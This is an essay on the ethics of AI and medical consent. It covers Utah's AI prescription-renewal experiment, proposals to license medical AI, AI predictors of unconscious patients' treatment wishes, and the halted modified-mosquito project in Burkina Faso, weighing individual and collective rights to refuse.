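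The state's case is that its elected legislature decides who may prescribe. As Doctronic pointed out in its proposal, lawmakers have already extended that right to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others who are not doctors, and they could presumably extend it to AI. In 2024 they told the AI office to run experiments. The office must report its findings to them every year and can end a programme at any time. But lawmakers voted only on the general scheme and not on this use of it, and one of the office's three objectives is to foster innovation. AP reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the renewals. An office that wants its experiments to succeed needs critics who have medical knowledge and some influence over what it does.

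The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves drugs and medical devices, could also claim authority. Daniel Aaron, who teaches law at the University of Utah and has a medical degree, told KUER that the AI meets the definition of a medical device. Doctronic considers it part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. The company's executives wouldn't tell AP whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA declined to comment in January, saying the matter was outside its remit. It later said that it had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation.

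Aaron worries that neither level of government is applying its normal checks. The FDA is leaving the programme to Utah, and Utah has agreed not to enforce its own rules. The sandbox provides other checks, including monthly reports and doctors' reviews, so patients have some protection. But the office that approved the experiment will also judge whether it has worked. If the FDA doesn't want to regulate such systems, it could at least say publicly what evidence it would expect from them, so that each state doesn't have to work this out for itself.

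### Licensing AI like a doctor

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that AI systems, like doctors, should have to earn a licence before they practise medicine. He told AP that Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He compares the present to the early twentieth century, when medical training in the United States was haphazard and had no national standards. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license medical AI.

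Utah is considering the idea as well. Slides for the medical board describe one version in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline the AI as it does doctors. Another option on the slides is to require evidence from structured trials.

A licence would have advantages over a private agreement with each company, because every system would have to meet the same published standard and patients would know what it had passed. Examiners could also test an AI much more thoroughly than a new doctor. They could have it process 10,000 old renewal requests, far more than they could watch a doctor handle, using cases in which doctors already know what happened to the patients. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, and a test like this could have provided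 them without putting anyone at risk.

Some parts of a medical licence don't transfer well to AI. Doctors are careful partly because they could lose their careers, but that threat doesn't work on software, so any penalty has to fall on the company. A licence also assumes that the doctor who passed the exam is the one who sees the patients, but a company can replace its model overnight. Mello warns that sellers may make large changes to a system after approval without the same scrutiny. A licence for AI should therefore cover one version doing one job, and any important change should require another test.

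Regulators would also need a plan for suspending an AI prescriber. When a doctor loses her licence, her patients can go to her colleagues. If a state suspended an AI that had been renewing prescriptions for half a million people, all of them would need a doctor within 90 days. Utah can currently end Doctronic's programme for any reason without much disruption, but ending a larger one may cause much more.

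The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, is more sceptical. Its chief executive, John Whyte, accepts that AI tools can help doctors but thinks the tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own. He told the Los Angeles Times that if they did, they should have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he didn't think they could. If a future system did better than doctors in a large independent trial, the AMA would need another reason to keep it out of routine work.

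### Refusing AI care

Patients in Utah can refuse Doctronic by not using it, but refusing AI is harder in a hospital that uses it in every scan and treatment plan. In 2020 the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI.

One of their reasons is that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it. They also point out that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and that people may reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care and society. A patient worried about these wider effects might refuse an AI even if she expected it to treat her better than a doctor would, for example because she thinks hospitals will stop employing doctors if everyone accepts AI.

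On Mill's view, she doesn't need a good reason to refuse treatment. But she also wants somebody else to treat her, at other people's expense. Patients can't normally choose their doctors' tools, and few would expect a laboratory to count their blood cells by hand. It seems fair to give her a stronger claim to a human when the AI makes a judgement about her treatment than when it takes a measurement. If human care became much more expensive, though, a public health service might reasonably offer it with a longer wait.

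Surveys suggest that many people would use such a right. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. In an experiment that Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge published in 2019, 40% of students offered a free stress assessment by a doctor signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer. The researchers found that people feared a machine would overlook what was unusual about them.

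Both studies are older than the systems now in use, and people may feel differently when the alternative is a long wait. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use of Doctronic was "off the charts", but he gave no figures. People who dislike AI also probably never signed up. Few patients declined to join the later Nairobi trial, and some of those who did may have been refusing the research rather than the AI.

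Utah's AI office reports that new patients in the state may wait weeks or months for an appointment. If a woman with five pills left accepts the AI because she can't wait that long, she has still made a choice, but her choice is better evidence of the doctor shortage than of how much she trusts the software.

In August 2025, Illinois restricted what patients can accept by banning companies from offering therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, passed the same year, instead requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they can do with personal information.

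The Illinois ban is easiest to defend for people in a crisis, who may be unable to judge whether a chatbot is helping them. It is harder to defend for a mildly anxious adult who knows she would be talking to software and can't afford a therapist. The law overrides her choice for her own good, but she can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested as a therapist. Illinois could allow supervised trials with willing adults, which would show whether AI therapy is safe enough to end the ban.

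## AI predictions of what an unconscious patient would choose

Patients in Utah who dislike AI prescribing can see a doctor instead, but an unconscious patient cannot accept or refuse treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. She survived, but lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later, a feeding tube was keeping her alive in a persistent vegetative state, in which patients may open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

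Families and doctors often face decisions like this. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. If the patient wrote instructions for this situation, called an advance directive, doctors should follow them. Otherwise a surrogate, usually a close relative, should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate chooses whatever seems best for her.

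*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would decide if she could understand her condition, and a moral claim, that other people ought to act on the answer. An AI might help with the factual question, but it cannot show that the moral claim is true.

### How often relatives guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates answer the factual question. Nobody can check a guess against the wishes of someone in a coma, so the studies used imaginary cases. Researchers asked people who could still decide whether they would want treatment if, for example, a stroke left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Each person's surrogate then tried to predict the answer. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526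 pairs of answers, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

The surrogates were right 68% of the time, so they did better than a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question but were still wrong in nearly one case in three. Pallimed's blog post *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006) notes that surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would appoint. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient did not do significantly better either.

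One reason may be that people assume their relatives think as they do. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships about hypothetical end-of-life decisions. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they would themselves. Other surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. In one study, 78% of surrogates cared more about the patient's well-being than about her preferences.

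### What the two predictors would use

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program, the patient preference predictor, to help surrogates. It would use a large survey of what treatment people would want if they had various illnesses. The program would relate their answers to personal details such as age, gender, education and religion, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains. If 80% of women similar to a patient said they would refuse long-term tube feeding, the program would estimate an 80% chance that she would refuse it.

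Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, want to base the prediction on S herself. They would further train a large language model on her emails, social media posts, medical records and any questionnaires she had answered about her values. Her family and friends could add what they knew. This model might predict that S would want the feeding to continue even though most women like her would not.

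| | What it uses | What it produces | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Memories of the patient | A decision, often with reasons | Doctors |
| Original predictor | Survey answers from similar people | The probability that she would want a treatment | Relatives and doctors |
| Personalised predictor | Her own writings, records and answers | Her likely choice, how sure she would be, and how much say she would give her family | Relatives and doctors |

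*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (P4 is Earp's abbreviation for the personalised predictor) argues that a P4 is unnecessary if the patient left evidence of her wishes and unhelpful if she left none. That is right if she left a clear letter or nothing at all. But many people leave something in between, such as a few remarks scattered over 20 years of emails, and software could find these more easily than a grieving husband could.

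Medical records can be a poor guide to what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders would mostly learn to predict what doctors wrote rather than patients' wishes.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that nobody has yet finished and formally tested a full personalised predictor. Researchers have tested simpler versions.

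*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic details, another used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and a third added personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best had an average accuracy of 70.6%.

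How impressive that is depends on how many participants wanted CPR. If 65% did, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

Researchers at Duke University tested whether GPT-4 could learn a patient's preferences from a few of their choices. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, they created 50 synthetic patients from real people's answers. Each made 48 choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Cheng reports an average accuracy of 70.5% in one experiment in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* In another, accuracy was 53%, little better than chance, when the model had seen five sample choices. It rose to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues warn in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that figures of about 70% came from data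 in which patients had similar preferences. It was therefore unclear whether the model could recognise unusual preferences.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure from Singapore, where 15 people trained an AI to represent them and each considered five scenarios about CPR. The AI's decisions matched theirs in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But these people had just told the AI what they cared about, whereas in practice a predictor might have to rely on something a patient wrote years earlier.

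No hospital had introduced a predictor by October 2025, according to PC Press' *Veštačka inteligencija na bolničkoj postelji*, a Serbian news report. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington was designing one that used patients' injuries, medical histories and earlier choices, but had not yet involved any real patients.

### A daughter and a more accurate computer

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has a severe stroke and cannot breathe without a machine. An AI predictor estimates a 78% chance that she would refuse the machine, but doesn't give a reason. Her daughter thinks she would accept it, because her mother said after visiting a friend in intensive care that she would put up with almost anything to stay alive. In tests on similar cases, the predictor was right 75% of the time and daughters 68%.

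It may seem obvious that the doctors should follow the predictor. But those figures do not show how often it is right when the daughter disagrees with it. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 such cases would turn out like this:

| | Daughter right | Daughter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor right** | 51 | 24 |
| **Predictor wrong** | 17 | 8 |

The predictor's answer differs from the daughter's in 41 cases, and it is right in 24 of them (59%). When their answers match, they are right in 51 of 59 cases (86%). So a prediction that matches what the daughter already believed should reassure her a good deal, while one that contradicts her is only a mild reason to change her mind.

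Always following the predictor would produce 75 correct decisions. If daughters overruled it every time they disagreed, the total would fall to 68. They could improve on 75 if they overruled it only when they had good evidence. For example, if they overruled it in 14 cases and were right in ten, the total would rise to 81. But relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient guessed no better than those who hadn't, so relatives may not be good at telling when their evidence is strong.

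### Whether a correct guess is enough

Even a predictor that was always right could not give the mother's consent. If a patient who is awake refuses an operation that a predictor gave him a 95% chance of accepting, his doctors must still respect his refusal. Similarly, if the mother is likely to wake up in two days, her doctors should keep the machine on and ask her when she wakes.

Supporters of predictors can accept all of this. The daughter's guess is not her mother's consent either, and someone has to decide while the mother is unconscious. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the software could draft a person's advance directive while she is well. She could then correct and approve the draft, so her doctors would be following her own choice rather than a prediction.

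Critics of the original predictor object that it relies on statistics about other people rather than on this patient's own will. If the mother had reasons to refuse the machine, her age of 74 was probably not among them. Starke and Jox, who helped build the Swiss predictor, argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her personal reasoning, which comes from knowing her and her life.

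Earp and colleagues reply that nobody expects this much of relatives. If a father told his son that he would not want treatment in a long coma, the son can pass that on without knowing why. This is a good defence of the personalised predictor, which might find a similar statement in an email and quote it. The family would need to check that the email existed, because language models sometimes produce false evidence. The reply works less well for the original predictor, which relies on strangers' survey answers rather than the patient's own decision.

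Statistics can also hide why people chose as they did. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor trained on such orders might estimate that a Black woman would want every possible treatment, even though some of the patients in its data avoided the orders mainly because they feared doctors would give up on them too soon. But for a patient with no relatives and no writings, statistics may be the only evidence of what she wanted. If doctors ignored them, they would have to rely on their own view of what was best for her.

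### What families would lose

Some relatives would feel that a computer had taken over one of the last things they could do for someone they love, and the patient might object for their sake. Earp and colleagues cite research in which 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know their preferences. A hospital that consulted only the computer would ignore the wishes of about one patient in five. The obvious solution is to ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, what it may read and how much weight its predictions should have.

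Deciding can also be a heavy burden. Wendler and Rid reviewed studies of 2,854 surrogates and found that many suffered emotionally for months or years, according to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*. A son who agrees to switch off his father's ventilator might find the decision easier to live with if a prediction based on his father's own words supported it, but harder if it didn't.

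Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, worries that families will trust the algorithm too much and stop having real conversations about what they want. People would then lose some of their ability to decide for each other, because relatives who had never talked about death would have little to go on when the software failed. There is only weak evidence that such conversations help relatives guess a patient's wishes more accurately, but they may still help a family make a decision without fighting and accept it afterward.

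### Wishes that change with illness

Healthy people may imagine they would rather die than depend on others, and then find they want to live. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same but about 30% changed unpredictably. If those changes reversed a yes or no, even a perfect record of patients' wishes before they fell ill would match only about 70% of their later wishes.

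This problem affects every way of deciding for someone else, including advance directives and the daughter's memory of what her mother said, though not equally. A daughter who visited last week may have noticed that her mother had become more frightened of dying, while a predictor trained on old emails would not reflect that change. Including recent conversations with doctors would make the predictor more up to date, if the patient had agreed to their use. But if a patient suddenly loses consciousness, nobody can find out how the illness itself would have changed her mind.

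### Longer life or more comfort

A system that recommends treatments can mislead patients even if its medical facts are correct. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that software that ranks treatments may impose values on patients, for example by putting longer life above comfort. A patient who would rather have one comfortable year than two miserable ones would then find her preferred treatment near the bottom of the list, and might not realise that the order depended on a value judgement. McDougall feared that this would bring back paternalism, with software instead of doctors determining what is best for patients.

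The Los Angeles Times article *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), written by doctors, describes an AI symptom checker that favoured an invasive procedure for a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those aims better. The doctors claim that AI cannot address what matters most to a patient. This seems too strong, because software can prompt patients to enter their goals. Making sure that its advice changes with those goals is harder.

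McDougall proposed letting patients' own values guide the ranking. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how four language models responded to such values. The researchers gave each model medical cases with a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life, and had it rate how aggressive its recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' advice reflected different default values even when patients stated no preference, so a hospital that chooses a model also chooses some of the values behind its advice. The researchers also asked each model whether the patient's values had influenced its recommendation. Doctors should not rely on the model's answer unless its advice changes when the values change.

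For an unconscious patient, someone also has to decide how sure to be before ending treatment. Let *p* be the probability that she would refuse it, *W* the harm of ending treatment she would have wanted, and *C* the harm of continuing treatment she would have refused. Ending treatment does less harm on average if

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *C*)

If wrongly letting the mother die is as bad as wrongly keeping her alive, the threshold for switching off the machine is a 50% chance that she would refuse it, so her 78% chance is enough. If wrongly letting her die is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and the machine stays on. More accurate predictions would not show which threshold is right. Ideally she would have chosen it in advance. A hospital that needs her bed should not set it alone, because it has an interest in a low threshold.

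Most of the very old patients in the study Bostrom cites were reluctant to live a shorter time in exchange for better health, so no one should assume that old people would choose comfort over a longer life.

### Advising relatives or replacing them

Earp and colleagues want predictors to advise relatives, and think that whoever has legal authority to decide should keep it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the proposal, told Kusterbeck that nobody has to follow the AI blindly. Others have argued that a predictor should replace the family if it is more accurate and less biased. The example of the 100 daughters gives one reason to use the predictor only as an adviser, since a relative with good evidence can correct some of its mistakes. Relatives can also question the doctors and respond if the patient's condition changes.

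A prediction meant to advise a family could easily end up replacing their judgment. An exhausted son who sees "78%" on a screen may accept it, especially if a language model has written a confident explanation underneath. Hospitals could reduce this risk by asking for his own view before showing him the prediction, as Greengrass suggests doing with doctors, and by telling him how often similar predictions are wrong.

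A predictor would have more influence in a case like S's, where it might settle a disagreement between relatives. Earp and colleagues discuss criticism from Biller-Andorno and colleagues, who think a predictor should be demonstrably more accurate than relatives before anyone uses it to resolve their disputes. The Swiss model's 70.6% accuracy is too close to the 68% in the 2006 review to meet that standard, although the model was more accurate than the partners in its own study.

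Predictors might do the most good for patients who have nobody to speak for them. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study could not name anyone they would trust with the decision. But these patients would also have no relative to notice an absurd prediction. A hospital could appoint an independent advocate to read the evidence behind the prediction, talk to the patient's neighbours and reject the prediction if it didn't fit what they said. Public guardians already make such decisions for people they have never met, and they could learn something about the patient from even an imperfect prediction.

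## Modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso and treatments individuals cannot refuse

Doctors treating an unconscious patient have to work out what one person would have wanted, but a measure that changes a whole district's insects or water affects thousands of people who may want different things. It reaches either all of them or none. A mother in Burkina Faso can decline a malaria vaccine for her child, but she could not opt out if scientists wiped out the local malaria mosquitoes.

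Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, hopes to do something like that. It worked in Burkina Faso from 2012 until August 2025, when the government shut it down 11 days after the consortium released some modified mosquitoes.

### Ordinary modified mosquitoes and gene drives

Only female mosquitoes bite, so males cannot give anyone malaria. In July 2019 Target Malaria released about 6,400 sterile males in the village of Bana. In August 2025 it released about 16,000 males modified to father almost only sons in the village of Souroukoudingan. Neither group carried a gene drive, the technology the project eventually wants to use.

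According to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, an ordinary genetic change passes to about half of an insect's offspring, while a gene drive passes to nearly all of them. A mosquito has two copies of most genes and passes one to each offspring. A gene drive cuts the unmodified copy, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so both copies carry it.

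Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a wild mosquito population carry a change. If the change neither helps nor harms the mosquitoes, it stays at about 1%. With a perfect gene drive, the share of copies carrying the change after *n* generations is 1 − 0.99^(2^*n*).

| Generation | Ordinary change | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 1% | 28% |
| 7 | 1% | 72% |
| 9 | 1% | 99% |

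A real drive would spread more slowly, especially one designed to reduce breeding. Target Malaria's drive disrupts a gene called *doublesex*, so affected females can't produce eggs, while males continue to spread the drive. In December 2025 the group's researchers reported that a drive that also produced mostly males had eliminated whole populations of caged mosquitoes. Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild.

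The 2025 release was a research step, and nobody expected 16,000 male mosquitoes in one village to reduce malaria much. Stopping it therefore deprived nobody of a working cure, but it may delay a later one.

### What a delay might cost

WHO's *The fight against malaria is bearing fruit in Burkina Faso* reports over 7.3 million recorded malaria cases and nearly 2,000 recorded deaths in 2025. The real death toll is probably much higher, because many people die without a clinic recording the cause. For west Africa, WHO's *World malaria report 2025* lists 26,600 reported deaths in 2024 but estimates 311,374, nearly 12 times as many. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* puts deaths in Burkina Faso at over 16,000 in 2023, but cites no source.

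If a gene drive halved malaria deaths in Burkina Faso, delaying it by a year would lead to about 1,000 more deaths based on the recorded death toll, or 8,000 based on the higher figure. But the gene drive might not work outside a cage, and then the delay would cause no additional deaths.

### Who agreed to the release

The project's scientists in Burkina Faso worked at a national research institute, the IRSS. They explained their research to villagers through plays in local languages, pictures and radio programmes, according to News Ghana's *Building trust, talent and technology to defeat malaria* (2025). Target Malaria (2025) says that the villages where it worked agreed to the 2025 release and that a national ethics committee approved it. The national biosafety agency permitted the release on 11 July, and the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion on 15 July.

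Critics doubt that this consultation amounted to informed consent, though on paper it was more than most people get about anything released near their homes. The journalist Zahra Moloo visited the area before the first release, and her *Cutting Corners on Consent* describes people on the edges of the villages who knew little about the project and could learn about it only from Target Malaria. *Burkina Faso*, published by Inf'OGM, a French website critical of genetic modification, alleges that the 2019 release went ahead without an independent risk assessment, informed consent from the communities or public involvement in the decision.

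Both critics oppose the project. Their accounts also predate the 2025 release by years, so villagers may have understood it better by then. Inf'OGM's point about money is stronger. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded Target Malaria, gave the African Union's development agency $2.35 million for its work promoting gene drives. A network run by the agency then trained members of Burkina Faso's biosafety committees. A country with few specialists has to find training somewhere, but its regulators should also hear from experts who have no stake in the outcome.

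### The order to stop

Police raided the IRSS a week after the 11 August release. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) quotes minutes of a later meeting at which scientists complained that officers had sealed their laboratories as crime scenes and searched everyone in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. The scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sent a team to spray insecticide in Souroukoudingan, which, like the release, a single resident could not easily have refused.

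The government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Kupferschmidt reported that it also cited a lack of public support. The biosafety reason needs more explanation, because the agency that had authorised the release six weeks earlier worked under the same ministry. "Limited impact" fairly describes the 2025 mosquitoes, but it is a poor reason to stop research whose later stages were meant to have a large impact.

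Local opponents had broader objections. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso, fears that reducing mosquito numbers could have unpredictable effects on the environment, and he wants safer ways to fight malaria. Federica Bernardini, who works on the technology at Imperial College London, responds that studies suggest other species don't depend heavily on these mosquitoes. Other critics pointed out that the eggs came from European laboratories and accused the project of using Africans as test subjects. Target Malaria said it had followed national law since 2012 and was still willing to cooperate.

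Some of the opposition rested on lies. Social media posts claimed that the mosquitoes would spread disease or sterilise people, according to passages of Kupferschmidt's report quoted by the blog jmason.ie in 2025. In the same passages, the security analyst Mark Duerksen links such campaigns in the region to Russian networks. He works for a centre funded by the US Department of Defense, so he is not a neutral observer of Russia, but the claims were false whoever spread them. Villagers who refuse because they think the insects will make them infertile have not made an informed refusal, but those who refuse because they don't want foreigners running experiments on local wildlife may understand the project perfectly well.

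### Malaria control since the project ended

As of 2026, the halt is still in force. Target Malaria hopes to start gene drive field trials in an African country with malaria by 2030. Researchers in Uganda are studying the male-producing mosquitoes indoors, but Nakkazi (2025) reports in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* that events in Burkina Faso upset their plans. Mark Benedict, a mosquito geneticist who used to work for the project, told Kupferschmidt that finding places for field tests had become much harder.

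Meanwhile, Burkina Faso has made progress by other means. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* reports that recorded malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025. The country distributed about 15 million treated bed nets in 2025 and extended malaria vaccination to every health district that August. This supports Tapsoba's view that there are alternatives, and families can refuse most of them individually. But nets and indoor spraying may become less effective, because both rely on insecticides and WHO has confirmed that mosquitoes in Burkina Faso resist at least one class of them.

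### Who has the right to decide

The people of Souroukoudingan had the best claim to decide about the 2025 release, since it took place where they live and its effects were likely to stay nearby. They would have a weaker claim to decide alone about a gene drive, because they would also be accepting it on behalf of people elsewhere who might never have heard of it. Moloo notes that wind can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles, at heights of 40 to 290 metres.

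International rules address this problem but don't solve it. In 2018 the 196 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, agreed on conditions for releasing gene-drive organisms. Moloo lists the conditions as a scientific risk assessment for each case, measures to manage the risks, and the "free, prior, and informed consent" of communities that might be affected. The decision is looser than her summary suggests. The consent condition applies only where appropriate and in line with national law, and governments can meet it by seeking consent or approval without necessarily obtaining it. The decision covers only gene drives, so it did not apply to the mosquitoes released in 2025.

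Under WHO's 2021 guidance on testing modified mosquitoes, research participants, such as people who give blood for a study or let scientists trap insects in their bedrooms, should give individual consent. For the release itself, WHO recommends engaging the community and seeking its agreement. This division is sensible, but the guidance is only advisory and cannot settle what a government should do when two communities disagree.

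The state has the legal power to decide, and it can weigh the interests of many villages at once. Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, took power in a coup in 2022, which weakens any claim that the halt reflected the will of the people. But the same government's agencies had approved the release in July, so supporters of the project can't consistently treat the approval as legitimate and dismiss the halt because of the coup.

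A government that shuts down a laboratory in the name of sovereignty may become less able to make its own decisions. Ifedayo Adetifa, who used to run Nigeria's public health agency, argues that African countries should assess the evidence themselves, own the data and keep the final decision. To do that, they need scientists who understand modified mosquitoes, and Target Malaria had spent years training such scientists at the IRSS.

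Burkina Faso also borders six other countries, and a gene drive that crossed the border would affect them too. If each of the seven governments independently had a 50% chance of approving a release, requiring all seven to agree would make the chance of a release 1 in 128, while letting any one go ahead alone would make it 127 in 128. Either rule would largely settle the outcome before anyone had assessed the evidence, so a regional body that assessed it and then voted would be better. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss how to regulate such technologies, which could be a start.

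Young children have the most to lose from malaria, but nobody consults them about mosquito releases. Children under five accounted for about 1,300 of the deaths recorded in 2025, roughly two-thirds. Substituted judgment doesn't help, because a two-year-old has no settled values from which to infer what she would choose. She does have an obvious interest in staying alive, and her parents usually represent it well. But a parent who opposes a release is also deciding for the neighbors' children.

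### A village veto or a majority vote

Imagine two neighbouring villages that share the same mosquitoes. A release works only if it covers both. Malaria kills four children a year in the smaller village and ten in the larger one, and the release would save all of them. All the adults vote:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller village | 100 | 500 |
| Larger village | 1,200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,300 | 700 |

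If each village has a veto, 500 people in the smaller one block the release and 14 children die every year, ten of them in the larger village, which wanted the release. The veto protects the smaller village from having its surroundings changed against its will, but it also gives that village control over what happens to its neighbours, and it would be odd to call that control self-government.

A majority vote allows the release by 1,300 to 700. The larger village gets what it wants, and 500 people in the smaller one have to accept a change they voted against and may never be able to undo. If the larger village always outvotes the smaller, this is the tyranny of the majority that Mill feared.

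The outcome under majority rule also depends on who gets to vote. Suppose the mosquitoes also fly to a nearby town, which votes 1,100 to 400 against. The release now loses by 1,800 to 1,700, although nobody in the villages has changed their mind. Whoever decides which people count as affected may therefore decide the result, and with a gene drive, the affected area could cover half a continent.

Mill's harm principle does little to settle the dispute. The larger village can say that the refusal leaves its children exposed to mosquitoes bred next door, while the smaller village can say that the release would impose a risk on people who never asked for it. Both are right, so the choice has to depend on how large and how lasting the harms are.

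A village veto seems reasonable during early research on mosquitoes whose modification dies out. The neighbours lose little, since the scientists can work somewhere else and nobody yet knows whether the method saves lives. A veto is much harder to defend once trials show that a release would save many children and do little damage. A vote of everyone in the affected region, with a threshold well above half, would then be fairer. In the example, 65% of people in the two villages were in favour, so a two-thirds rule would still have blocked the release. Someone would have had to persuade 34 more people, perhaps by answering their objections or promising to pay for any damage.

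In the meantime, the larger village could use nets, medicines and vaccines without the smaller one's permission. A village that blocks a release should at least help pay for these supplies if it can.

### Amodei's opt-out problem

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could bring cures very quickly, but he also worries that some people won't want them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he calls this "the opt-out problem" and compares it to the anti-vaccine movement. He fears a vicious circle in which the people least able to make good decisions reject technologies that would improve their decisions, fall further behind and end up as an underclass.

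He does not think it is "ethically okay to coerce people". He suggests improving public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, and expects most people to accept the technology eventually, as they usually have with new technology. Mill, who allowed persuasion but not compulsion, could have endorsed this approach.

One objection is that autonomy includes the right to refuse, so refusal is only sometimes a problem to solve. A woman who turns down an AI-made cure for her arthritis because she distrusts the company has used her right to decide. If others treat her refusal as proof that she makes bad decisions, nothing she says can count in her favour. Amodei's vicious circle is also more plausible for a drug that sharpens thinking than for one that heals joints.

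His worry is more serious when people refuse because of lies, or because past mistreatment gave them good reason for distrust. Leaving them alone would respect their choice but might leave their children sick. Clinics could correct the false claims and keep the offer open, so people who refused this year could accept next year, and their children could decide for themselves when they grew up.

AI could help by explaining the science, provided that it also explains the good reasons to refuse. An AI whose owner sells the cure might leave those out. The explanations might also fail if people distrust their source. Target Malaria struggled in Burkina Faso because many opponents distrusted the foreign organisation doing the explaining, and an American company's chatbot would probably not have reassured them.

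Amodei also observes that individuals tend to adopt new technologies, while the ones that really get stuck, such as nuclear power, usually depend on collective political decisions. Elsewhere in the essay he lists gene drives among the simpler ways to get rid of disease, because they need only one or a few centralised actions rather than millions of individual treatments. These points are in tension because a single government can stop a centralised action, as Burkina Faso's did. Treating people individually is slower, but those who want treatment can accept it even if others refuse.

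### Which AI-made cures raise the same problem

Most cures that AI might produce would be nothing like a gene drive:

| Treatment | Can one person refuse it? | Does refusing affect others? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis pill | Yes | Hardly | Yes, usually by stopping the pill |
| Measles vaccine | Yes | Yes, through infection | No, but it affects only the person vaccinated |
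| Modified mosquitoes without a drive | No | Yes, if the village blocks the release | Mostly, since the change should die out |
| Gene drive | No | Yes, possibly across borders | Perhaps not |

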